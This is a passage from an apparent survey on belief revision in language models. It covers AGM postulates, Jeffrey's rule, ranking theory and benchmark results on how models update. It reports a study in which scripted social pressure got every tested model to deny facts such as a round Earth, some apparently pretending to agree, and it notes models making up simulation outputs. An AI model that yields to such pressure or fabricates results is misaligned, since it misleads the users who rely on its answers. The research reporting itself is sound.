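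Learning of the sale can destroy the belief in Ann only if the threshold *t* is above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. For the belief to be lost, the credence that both are true must be less than *t* times the credence in the sale. The credence in the sale is itself less than *t*, because if the model had already believed in the sale, closure would have committed it to believing both, and learning of the sale could not have removed the belief in Ann. So the credence in both is below *t*². It must also be above 1 − *t*, or the model would have ruled out the combination. Both conditions can hold only if *t*² is greater than 1 − *t*, which gives the bound above. Below that bound, an agent with consistent and closed beliefs never violates preservation. The conflict also disappears at a threshold of 100%, because conditioning can't lower a credence of 1.

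Shear and Fitelson interpret the threshold as an attitude to risk. If a false belief is *w* times as bad as a true one is good, an agent does best on average by believing the claims whose credence is at least *w* / (1 + *w*). A threshold of 82% fits an agent for whom this ratio is about 4.6, whereas agreement with AGM is guaranteed only up to a ratio of about 1.6. Shear and Fitelson also prove that when the two methods disagree over preservation, the AGM agent holds all the threshold agent's beliefs and some extra ones. In this example, the extra beliefs include "a rival bought the company and Ann stayed". It is hard to see why a model that gives medical or legal advice should take on such beliefs when its errors are so harmful.

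### Can one theory satisfy both?

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, which Shear and Fitelson discuss, keeps both AGM and a Lockean threshold. An agent should believe a claim only if its credence in the claim would stay high after learning anything consistent with its beliefs. If "high" means above 50%, the belief that Ann has the job qualifies. The worst possible news is that the sale happened or Ann left or both, and that would still leave a credence of 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%. After learning of the sale, Leitgeb's agent still believes that Ann has the job. But the threshold has to drop from 82% before the sale to 67% or lower after it. A developer who chose 82% because mistakes would be serious could reasonably object to that change.

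Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, keep conditioning and give up AGM. They want revision to track conditioning, so that forming beliefs and then revising them gives the same result as conditioning and then forming beliefs. They prove that AGM revision can't do this under any sensible rule for getting beliefs from credences. Their alternative rules out an answer to a question if it is far less probable than the most probable answer. This keeps beliefs consistent, but as Shear and Fitelson point out, it allows belief in very improbable claims. If one candidate for a job has a 5% chance and 950 others have 0.1% each, the first is 50 times as probable as any rival, and an agent that treats those odds as decisive will believe that the first candidate got the job. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) also makes belief relative to a question,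 and its principles are much weaker than AGM's but stronger than those of a plain threshold.

### Ranking theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built a closer link between the two traditions. In his ranking theory, every possible world has a rank of 0, 1, 2 and so on, according to how surprising it would be. A sentence has the rank of the least surprising world in which it is true, and an agent believes the sentence if its negation has a rank above 0. Goldszmidt and Pearl interpret ranks as orders of magnitude of probability, so if rank 1 means roughly one in ten, rank 2 means roughly one in a hundred. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding ranks, and adding probabilities corresponds to taking the smaller rank.

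Ranks have counterparts of all the operations discussed so far. To revise as AGM requires, the agent raises the rank of every world in which the new sentence is false until the sentence's negation has a rank of at least 1. The counterpart of Jeffrey's rule sets that rank to a given number, and the counterpart of Pearl's likelihood ratio shifts it by a given number. Boutilier and colleagues also rank whole histories, including what the agent observes, so a page naming the wrong person can be more or less surprising. Their ranking is in effect a source model without exact probabilities.

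If each rank represents a factor of ten, the 19 to 1 odds against Ben round to one rank, so the agent starts by disbelieving "Ben has the job" at rank 1. The page's likelihood ratio of 9 also rounds to one rank and cancels the initial disbelief, leaving the agent with no opinion. After a second independent page, the agent believes that Ben has the job, while the exact calculation gives a probability of 81%.

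However, ranking theory makes AGM and probability agree by assuming gaps that ordinary credences often lack. A ranking agent that believes Ann has the job and hasn't ruled out a sale must give rank 0 to "sale and Ann stays" and at least rank 1 to "sale and Ann leaves". It will therefore still believe Ann has the job when it learns of the sale, as AGM requires. But the credences in those two cases were 20% and 10%, which differ by a factor of two, far less than an order of magnitude. Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge another limitation: small doubts never add up. An agent that believes each of a thousand pages is accurate must also believe that all thousand are.

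### What happens to trust in the page

Jeffrey's rule and the source model give the same answer about the company's strategy but different answers about whether the page is reliable. Before the report, the model's credence that the page is reliable is 80% whether or not Ben has the job. The table compares the results of applying Jeffrey's rule to the claim, using 32% as the input, and of conditioning on the report.

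| | Before | Jeffrey's rule on the claim | Conditioning on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben has the job, page reliable | 4.0% | 25.7% | 28.6% |
| Ben has the job, page unreliable | 1.0% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| Ben doesn't, page reliable | 76.0% | 54.3% | 0% |
| Ben doesn't, page unreliable | 19.0% | 13.6% | 67.9% |

The third row shows the error. Jeffrey's rule leaves a credence of 54% that the page is reliable and that Ben doesn't have the job it lists for him, even though a reliable page in this model never lists someone who doesn't have the job. Trust in the page stays at 80% when it should fall to 29%.

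This happens because rigidity fails. The credence that the page is reliable should rise from 80% to 89% given that Ben has the job, and fall to 0% given that he doesn't. Jeffrey's rule keeps both at 80%, even though the report is direct evidence about the page's reliability.

If the next sentence on the page also named Cara as finance director, a model that made this mistake would raise its credence that she holds the post to 32% as well, instead of the 9% that conditioning on both reports gives. Using a finer set of possibilities, as Wagner does for the green lamp, works here too, but the new credences then have to come from the source model.

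### What is the sentence in the prompt for?

So far the sentence about Ben has been a report, which the model has to weigh. Prompts can also contain stipulations. If a user writes "Assume that Ben is chief executive. Who signs the accounts?", the answer is Ben. Replying that he probably doesn't have the job, or averaging over the possibilities, would ignore the assumption. The success postulate therefore suits stipulations, even though it is awkward for reports.

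Accepting a stipulation is temporary. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) works with the common view that supposing is provisional revision, in which one temporarily treats a sentence as true and adjusts other opinions to fit. The model's actual credence that Ben has the job should stay at 5% throughout. The paper's results also support treating conditioning as the probabilistic version of revision, and a rule called imaging as the probabilistic version of update, in which the world itself changes. Imaging moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world where the supposition holds. A model asked to suppose that Ben in fact has the job should infer that its training data are out of date, but it shouldn't infer this when asked what would happen if Ben had the job.

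Many sentences come with no sign of which kind they are. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe this problem in model editing, where researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question. A typical edit is a bare sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source, evidence or conversation around it. Hase and colleagues observe that evaluations don't separate cases where a model should defer to such a request from cases where it should resist a false one, and that the right behavior is undefined until someone separates them. Their subject is changes to weights, but a bare sentence in a prompt lacks the same context.

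Complete corrigibility is the property of a model that accepts any edit to its beliefs. If everyone trusted a new belief, they would want the model to adopt it no matter how badly it fit with the old ones. To check that an editing method can do this, researchers have to test edits that overturn many other beliefs, but nobody knows what the consequences of those edits should be. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Milder edits raise a similar problem. Accepting that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots leaves open whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. Success requires only that the model accept the edited sentence, and the person requesting the edit hasn't supplied an ordering for choosing among the alternatives.

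In their own experiment, Hase and colleagues trained a language model with 83 million parameters on sentences about an invented world based on Wikidata, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. They gave each edit a definite weight as evidence, counting it either as 1,000 new observations or as just enough to bring the Bayesian credence to 95%. When they changed where a person had studied, the language model learned the new fact every time. But when this should also have changed another answer, such as the person's likely occupation, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. It therefore passed the test of success but usually failed to spread the change to related claims, which Jeffrey's rule does well. Because the model was small and was edited by a brief round of fine-tuning, the result is only weak evidence about how a large model treats its prompt.

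### Do the standards divide the work?

To a large extent, the three standards have separate uses. The source model sets the credence in a reported claim, Jeffrey's rule adjusts the model's other credences to fit it, and AGM governs what a model should accept for the sake of argument. Jeffrey's rule can also handle a stipulation, by treating it as a new credence of 1.

But the division fails for the sale of Ann's company. Suppose a user writes, "Assume that a rival bought the company. Is Ann still chief executive?" The AI accepts the sale under both standards, so the conflict isn't about sources. AGM revision gives an unqualified yes, while the credences support only "probably". The second answer is better because the user may need to know about the doubt. If a form has room for only one name, the AI can enter Ann's as its best guess without believing that she is still chief executive.

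None of the three standards covers how to decide what a sentence calls for, such as weighing a report or reasoning from a stipulation, and the wording is a poor guide. "Ben is chief executive now, so draft him a letter" looks like a report, but the user mainly wants a letter addressed to Ben, and the model can write one while mentioning that its own information names Ann. "Assume that 40 grams is a safe dose. How much can my father take?" looks like a stipulation, and in an exam question the model could simply work out what follows. Here someone may take the dose, so the model should treat the figure as a claim about the world and weigh it as it would any other report.

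## Do language models revise their conclusions as AGM asks?

AGM revision begins once a reasoner has accepted a new sentence, so the fairest tests tell the model exactly what to accept. The experimenter gives a model some premises and a question, then changes a premise and asks again. The premises determine the right answer, so nobody has to estimate how reliable a source is.

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) introduced an early test of this kind, Belief-R, in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*. It is based on the way people withdraw a conclusion when they learn of a condition it might depend on. For example, people who are told that the porter opens the door if a visitor rings, and that a visitor has rung, readily conclude that the porter opened the door. They become less sure on reading that the porter opens the door if he is on duty. Wilie and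 colleagues tested about 30 models, which generally did poorly. Models that were good at withdrawing conclusions were often bad at keeping those that a new premise didn't affect.

Puzzles like this are an awkward test of AGM, though. Under the vacuity postulate, an agent keeps its old beliefs when a new sentence is consistent with them. The sentence about being on duty contradicts nothing before it, so AGM requires the model to keep believing that the porter opened the door. Withdrawing that belief is right only if the first rule meant "normally". A model that kept the belief may have taken the premises literally.

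### What happens when one premise changes?

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) uses smaller changes with clearer answers, in puzzles drawn from two existing collections of logic problems. The model judges a claim "True", "False" or "Uncertain", then sees the premises again with one edit and answers a second time. The edit adds a fact that supports the claim, adds one that defeats it, removes one that supported it, or adds an irrelevant one. In AGM's terms, adding a supporting or irrelevant fact calls for expansion, adding a defeating fact calls for revision, and removing a fact calls for contraction.

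The table gives the results for four small open models. The columns for outdated answers and needless changes count only puzzles that the model got right before the edit.

| Model | Puzzles | Right before the edit | Right after | Kept an outdated answer | Changed needlessly | "Uncertain" after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
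| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

Qwen3-1.7B was right every time a supporting fact arrived and wrong every time one disappeared or a defeating fact arrived, so it could expand its beliefs but not contract or revise them. The smallest model answered "Uncertain" to everything after the edit. That is the right answer when a claim has lost its support, so the model's accuracy rose without any sign that it had followed the change. Phi-4-mini did much better, and some of its "Uncertain" answers were correct, but it also changed some answers in response to an irrelevant fact, which violates AGM's vacuity postulate.

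These figures are weak evidence about large models. No model had more than about four billion parameters. There were only 20 puzzles, so each answer changes the accuracy by five percentage points. Dhanda also compared the probabilities of the three labels directly, so the models could not generate any reasoning before answering.

### Why would a model call evidence damaging and keep its conclusion?

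*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested larger models over whole conversations. A program generates puzzles about invented words, so that a model can't recall the answer from training. A conversation might state that kitylus are normally atool and that Deraw is a kitylu, then ask whether Deraw is atool. Each later message adds one fact, and the program works out the correct answer from the rules. Some puzzles, like this one, involve rules with exceptions, and others involve categories whose members inherit properties. The main test had 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. Nine models took it, one of them both with and without extended reasoning before each answer.

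Sadhu and colleagues tested how models that had just answered yes responded to a new fact. The correct response was to repeat the answer if the fact supported it and change the answer if the fact defeated it. On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating facts, about 94 percentage points below its accuracy after supporting ones. On inheritance puzzles the gap was 25 points. Nearly all the models showed such a gap, which Sadhu and colleagues call confirmation bias. But a model that merely repeated its last answer would produce the same gap, so the cause may be the inertia that Dhanda found rather than a preference for supporting evidence.

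In the puzzles about exceptions, the models also had to classify each fact as strengthening or weakening the case for the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening it, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. For the 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. By AGM's standard, a model that makes this error satisfies success by accepting the new fact, but violates consistency by keeping a conclusion that the fact rules out.

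A more charitable interpretation is that the model may have treated "normally" as a matter of degree. A fact can lower an agent's credence in a claim from 95% to 85% and still leave the claim believable, so "weakened" and "still yes" don't contradict each other. Under DERELAB's rules the fact is decisive, so such a model would have misunderstood the puzzle without contradicting itself.

It is also unclear whether the models had a stable assessment of the evidence. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the fact first and the conclusion second, the share of defeating facts that Gemma-4-31B labeled correctly fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's share fell from 80% to 41%. A model that had recognized a fact as damaging should have been able to report this whichever question came first.

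Extended reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on rules with exceptions from 67 percentage points to less than one. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a gap of 67 points, and two Gemma models had gaps below 10 points without extended reasoning. The test included only two reasoning configurations, so it is hard to say how much reasoning helps in general.

Irrelevant facts gave a cleaner test of vacuity. In puzzles with branching categories, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the facts about other branches, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. GPT-5.1 also answered between 70% and 97% of inheritance questions correctly, depending on their type and difficulty, so inertia alone doesn't explain its stability here. Changing answers in response to irrelevant facts may therefore be mostly a problem of weaker models.

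### Can a model accept a premise that contradicts its training?

Tests of knowledge conflict involve what a model learned in training, which tests with invented words exclude. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first looked for answers that a model gave consistently when they rephrased a question. They then gave the model a passage that supported its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage said that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

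In one task, the prompt told the model to answer only from the passage. The passage was therefore a stipulation, and the success postulate is the right standard. All six models did worse when the passage contradicted their training. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped the most and was about 31 percentage points lower for absurd passages than for supporting ones. The other five were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The pattern may be less uniform than the main results suggest. In a separate check of differently worded instructions, Mistral-7B scored higher with plausible passages that contradicted its training than with supporting ones.

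GPT-5.2 also had trouble with the opposite instruction. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and 33.7% when the passage was plausible but contradicted its memory. Making the model rely more on its context would correct its failure to adopt premises when it should, but worsen its failure to set them aside when told to.

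The problem can also affect the tests, since researchers often use one model to grade another. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.90, but their average agreement with the model was only 0.79. GPT-4o marked wrong an answer that followed a passage recommending motor oil for toothache, because the advice was dangerous.

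The study also bears on extensionality, AGM's requirement that wording make no difference. Saying a sentence twice is logically equivalent to saying it once. Yet models told to rely on a contradictory passage did so more often when Sun and colleagues repeated it several times. Repeating the passage worked about as well as adding an explanation of why it was right, and sometimes better.

This looks like a clear violation, and the source model would also give a second copy no weight. But the repetition may have reinforced the instruction rather than the claim. When the prompt told models to answer from memory, repeating the passage distracted them less than the explanation did, as one would expect if repetition hadn't made them believe the claim much more.

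### Does anything in a model act like entrenchment?

Under AGM, a reasoner that must give up some of its beliefs gives up the less entrenched ones. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs that models would protect. They chose five: the Earth is not flat, the Apollo landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They then pressed each model to deny these beliefs, using a script of up to 20 steps. They appealed to friendship, raised general doubts about the model's knowledge, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised its style of argument, but never offered evidence about the claims themselves.

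They tested eight models in autumn 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five runs for each model and claim. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement in any run. Every model gave in at some point. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, often in response to appeals to friendship. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 resisted those appeals, but gave in after agreeing that all their information came from training data they couldn't check.

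What AGM requires here depends on what counts as the input, which Friedman and Halpern complained that AGM leaves unclear. If the model learned only that "My knowledge comes from data I can't check", vacuity requires it to keep its belief that the Earth is round, because the two are consistent. But if the input is the user's statement that the Earth is flat, success requires the model to accept it. The sensible view is that the user's statement was a report without evidence, so the model had no reason to accept it as an input.

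Suspending judgement on 2 + 2 = 4 is a different kind of failure. If we count arithmetic as part of the background logic, closure puts 2 + 2 = 4 in every belief set, so no input could justify giving it up.

The study shows that models can give up these beliefs, but not how often they do. It also doesn't establish that models have no entrenchment ordering, because entrenchment is comparative and Sokol and colleagues didn't test whether models would have given up more peripheral beliefs sooner. The paper mentions earlier work by Kim and Thorne in which models sometimes protected central facts but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

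Some of the models may also have been pretending to agree. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described a world where the sun circles overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues discouraged pretence in their prompts and excluded answers that a model openly presented as hypothetical, but they accept that unannounced pretence remains possible. If so, the model was reasoning competently from a supposition it should have declined to adopt.

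### Dropping a belief or explaining the conflict

A reasoner facing a contradiction can add new beliefs as well as give up existing ones. Suppose someone believes that the chief executive signs the accounts and that Ben is chief executive, then learns that Ben didn't sign them. They could give up the rule or doubt that Ben has the job. They could also suppose that Ben was ill and a deputy signed, which adds a new belief about Ben and means the rule has exceptions.

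*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three studies in which people consistently preferred revisions built around an explanation, even when these appeared to change more than necessary. This held whether the researchers supplied the explanation or participants had to think of one themselves.

This preference conflicts with the popular description of AGM as a theory of minimal change, but not with the AGM postulates. Inclusion places no limit on the revised beliefs when the new sentence contradicts the old ones, so a model can invent an explanation, such as that Ben was ill, without violating the postulate, even if the explanation is false.

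*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested whether 13 models could produce explanations that made two apparently contradictory statements compatible. Longer reasoning was associated with less success, the reverse of what happened with Qwen3-32B in DERELAB. Harder pairs may have caused both the longer reasoning and the failures, so shorter reasoning might not have helped. One study tested only people and the other only models, so they can't show whether a model would make the same choice as a person about Ben.

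### Which postulates do the tests cover?

*AGM-Bench* tests the postulates most directly. Its 2,400 synthetic scenarios cover success, consistency, inclusion, vacuity, extensionality, a condition it calls preservation, and Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. It tested seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. All seven usually accepted the new sentence and avoided contradictions, but they regularly violated inclusion and dropped unrelated beliefs.

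The high rate of success seems to conflict with the results of Sun and colleagues. A likely reason is that models learned little or nothing in training about the synthetic scenarios. If so, models replace a premise they have just read much more readily than a fact they learned in training. A test that uses only invented facts would then overstate how well a model handles knowledge conflicts.

AGM-Bench uses "preservation" to mean keeping unrelated beliefs, whereas Shear and Fitelson use it for a postulate equivalent to vacuity. A model that fails to preserve beliefs in the first sense violates AGM only if the new sentence is consistent with its old beliefs. If the new sentence contradicts them, the model violates only an extra condition that some logicians add to protect unrelated beliefs.

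Repeated revision was harder for the models. They kept information that a later message had retracted and gave up beliefs that nothing had challenged. The models trained to reason did better on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. This matters for long conversations. *ReviseQA*, by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, also tests these, adding and removing premises over several turns.

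AGM-Bench does not list closure among its postulates. Puzzles that require a model to work out consequences, including DERELAB's, provide indirect evidence about closure, as does Hase and colleagues' experiment with edited facts.

No one appears to have directly tested the two postulates about conjunctions, superexpansion and subexpansion, but a test would be easy to build. The model could learn that Ben has the job and lives in Leeds from a single message in one conversation, and from two separate messages in another. It should end up with the same beliefs about Ann in both, as long as the second fact doesn't contradict what it believes after learning the first.

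Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that inclusion and vacuity are special cases of these postulates, in which the first thing the agent learns is a tautology. Learning a tautology should not change a consistent agent's beliefs. So a model that violates inclusion, as all seven in AGM-Bench did, either violates superexpansion too or changes its beliefs when told a tautology.

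## Do language models' probabilities move as Bayes' and Jeffrey's rules require?

A test of AGM needs only a "yes", "no" or "uncertain" from the model. To test Bayes' and Jeffrey's rules, a researcher must first get a numerical credence from the model, and the result depends a good deal on how the researcher asks.

### Getting a number out of a model

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events, such as whether a forthcoming Spider-Man film would score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They checked whether each model's answers to related questions obeyed three rules. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities should add up to 100%. An event should be at least as probable as any narrower event it includes, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. An agent that breaks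 these rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it considers fair but is certain to lose money on. For example, if it gives one horse in a two-horse race a 60% chance and the other 50%, it will pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on each horse, that together return $1 whichever horse wins.

When each question was asked in a separate chat, nearly every model broke each rule more than half the time. When the related questions were asked in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Filbry and colleagues think the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting set of credences shared across chats.

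Both methods have drawbacks. In a single chat, a model can see its earlier answer and choose the next one to match, so it may score well just by subtracting the first answer from 100. In a test of updating, the main risk of a single chat is that the model will stay close to a prior it has just stated. In separate chats, ordinary variation between answers can look like incoherence.

The format of the answer matters too. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how probable a statement was, then asked again with one extra sentence that people had labeled as supporting or undermining it. The models gave either one number or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. The table shows how often the answers were extreme (5% or less, or 95% or more) and how far they moved on average in the labeled direction.

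| Model | Extreme answers, one number | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one number | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Extreme answers complicate a test of Bayes' rule, because a prior of 100% can't rise and its log-odds are infinite. But asking for five estimates to avoid them makes OLMo-2 appear about a third as responsive to the same sentences. The stronger model is much less sensitive to the format.

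Researchers can also infer a model's credence from how it continues a text instead of from its answer to a question. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models information about a biased coin and measured their credences both ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, a list of 64 tosses strongly affected the probability of heads as the next word but hardly changed the model's estimate of how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. A sentence stating the coin's bias strongly affected that estimate but hardly changed the next-word probability, so someone who looked only at the next word would conclude that the model had ignored the sentence.

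Models' actions offer a check on all these numbers. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) has models choose a series of experiments and compares the beliefs in their written reasoning with the beliefs their choices imply. It finds that the two are well correlated. However, this doesn't show that the beliefs are coherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent may sincerely hold beliefs that don't form a consistent probability distribution.

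### Comparing updates with the model's own likelihoods

Suppose a model considers the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" four times as probable from someone whose favorite author is Jane Austen as from someone who prefers Shakespeare. On reading that sentence, it should multiply its odds for Austen over Shakespeare by four. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, built a score on this idea, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For evidence x and two candidates c₁ and c₂, they calculate:

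expected update = log(P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂))

observed update = log(P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)) − log(P(c₁) / P(c₂))

Each probability comes from the token probabilities of a separate instance of the model, so the model can't copy an earlier answer. The coefficient is the correlation between the two updates, and is calculated over 6,460 cases for each model. A perfect Bayesian would score 1, because Bayes' rule makes the two updates equal.

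The scores ranged from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Larger models generally scored higher, and the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was 0.906. Fluri and colleagues, however, had earlier found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier, error-based measure penalised models for making more confident predictions.

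The correlation between observed and expected updates shows whether a model updates more when it should, but not whether it updates enough. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of observed against expected updates measures how far a model moves relative to how far it should, and it was below 1 for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.457, so evidence that should have multiplied the model's odds by four typically multiplied them by about 1.9.

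The shallow slope doesn't prove that the models updated too little. Noise in the measured likelihoods would flatten the slope even if the updates were right on average. The likelihood is also the probability of an exact sentence, which depends on phrasing as well as meaning, and the slope was flatter when the evidence sentences were less probable. The models were fairly small and lacked the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the steady rise with size may not extend to the models people use now.

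*BASIL* (2025) adapts the idea by comparing a model's stated posterior with the one its stated prior implies. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies a similar correlation to games with hidden information and finds that updating is roughly Bayesian at first but becomes less so as the interaction goes on.

### Problems with an exact answer

A model can be consistent with its own likelihoods even when those likelihoods are absurd. Coin tosses avoid this problem because anyone can calculate the right posterior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested began with a bias towards heads. Telling models without instruction training how often the coin landed heads had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Putting actual tosses in the prompt worked much better. Three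 tosses clearly improved the models' estimates, but even a hundred didn't make them fully correct.

Gupta and colleagues also showed models 50 tosses from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, then 50 from one that landed heads 25% of the time. The models adjusted faster than a Bayesian who counts every toss equally. Their behavior fitted a rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier tosses by a constant slightly below 1 with each new toss. With a constant of 0.9, for example, the whole history could never count for more than ten tosses. Discounting old tosses makes sense if the coin may change, as it did here, but it wastes evidence if the coin stays the same.

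Filbry and colleagues set a harder problem, using invented proteins so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The prompt gave eight classes of protein, a prior probability for each, and the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. To identify an unknown protein, the model could choose up to six experiments, and it had to state its new probabilities after each. A second task, a version of Twenty Questions about animals, gave no likelihoods, so Filbry and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with those implied by its own judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer.

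All five models in the main tests did badly when they had to answer immediately. By the end, they gave the truth a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. Newer models often picked the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

The three models that could reason before answering did much better when they did so. On the protein task, their probabilities were almost exactly right, however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

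Filbry and colleagues then made the protein task too complicated for an exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and models in this position sometimes made up the simulation's output. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

Calculating a posterior is no longer a serious obstacle for a model that can reason and run code. But to update on a web page about Ben, the model also needs the probability that an outdated page would name him, which it can't get from the page or by arithmetic.

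### How many observations is a belief worth?

Two beliefs with the same credence can change by different amounts given the same new evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both expect heads half the time, but the next toss should move the first person much further. Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is worth.

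For a Bayesian who starts with no preference among the coin's possible biases, the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 32 heads in 64 tosses, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. If only four of the next 16 tosses are heads, it falls to 37/82, or 45%. After one head in two tosses, the prediction is also 50%, but the same 16 tosses would lower it to 30%.

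To measure weight in a language model, Li and colleagues gave it evidence with different proportions of heads, π, then added m new tosses with a proportion of heads κ. They fitted a line to the model's final answers:

final answer = c + a × π + S × κ

Here a measures how much of the old belief remains, S measures how strongly the new tosses count, and c is a constant. The weight is then:

w = m × a / S

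For a Bayesian with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w = 16 × 4 = 64, the number of old tosses. If a model pulls all its answers halfway towards 50%, a and S both halve and w stays the same. So w distinguishes a model that gives evidence the wrong weight from one that only avoids extreme probabilities.

Li and colleagues presented the same 64 coin tosses to nine open models either as a list or as a summary, such as "32 heads and 32 tails". A Bayesian would give either version the weight of 64 tosses. The models gave the list the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary the weight of between 9 and 151. The table shows the five models with the most parameters, leaving out Gemma 3 27B because it didn't give usable answers to one of the questions. The first question asks for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and the second asks for the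 probability that the next toss is heads.

| Model | List, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The errors don't shrink as models get larger. The largest model gives the summary less than half the weight of the list when asked about the next hundred tosses, but nearly the same weight when asked about the next one. Layout also matters. When Li and colleagues continued the original list with the 16 new tosses instead of starting a new line, the new tosses had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's next-word probabilities.

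They propose that a model stores an answer but not the weight of evidence behind it, and estimates that weight again from the text each time it answers. Two further experiments fit this. In the first, they stopped Llama from looking back at the first 48 of 64 tosses. Although it had already processed the last 16 with the earlier ones in view, it kept only 34% of the belief's content and 29% of its weight. In the second, they changed a model's answer by adding a vector to its internal activations, so the prompt held no evidence for the new answer that the model could reread. In two small models, sixteen new tosses removed most of this change, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. But Qwen3.8-27B kept the change about as well as it kept an ordinary belief.

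Reasoning largely solved the problem here too. Three of the Qwen models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether they were listed or summarized. The models used the written total even when they had miscounted, which supports the idea that the weight comes from the text. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons, and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the list's weight.

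These results are about coins, but a model also has to weigh old evidence against new when it judges a website. Suppose a note in the prompt says that a site was right in 51 of 64 checks, and the site is then right in only four of the next 16. A Bayesian's estimate of the site's accuracy falls from 79% to 68%. If a model counted the note as only nine checks, its estimate would fall to 47%, and if it counted the note as 151, its estimate would fall only to 74%. AI systems often replace long conversations with summaries like this note to save space, so errors of this size could easily affect which sources they trust.

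### Evidence of unknown strength

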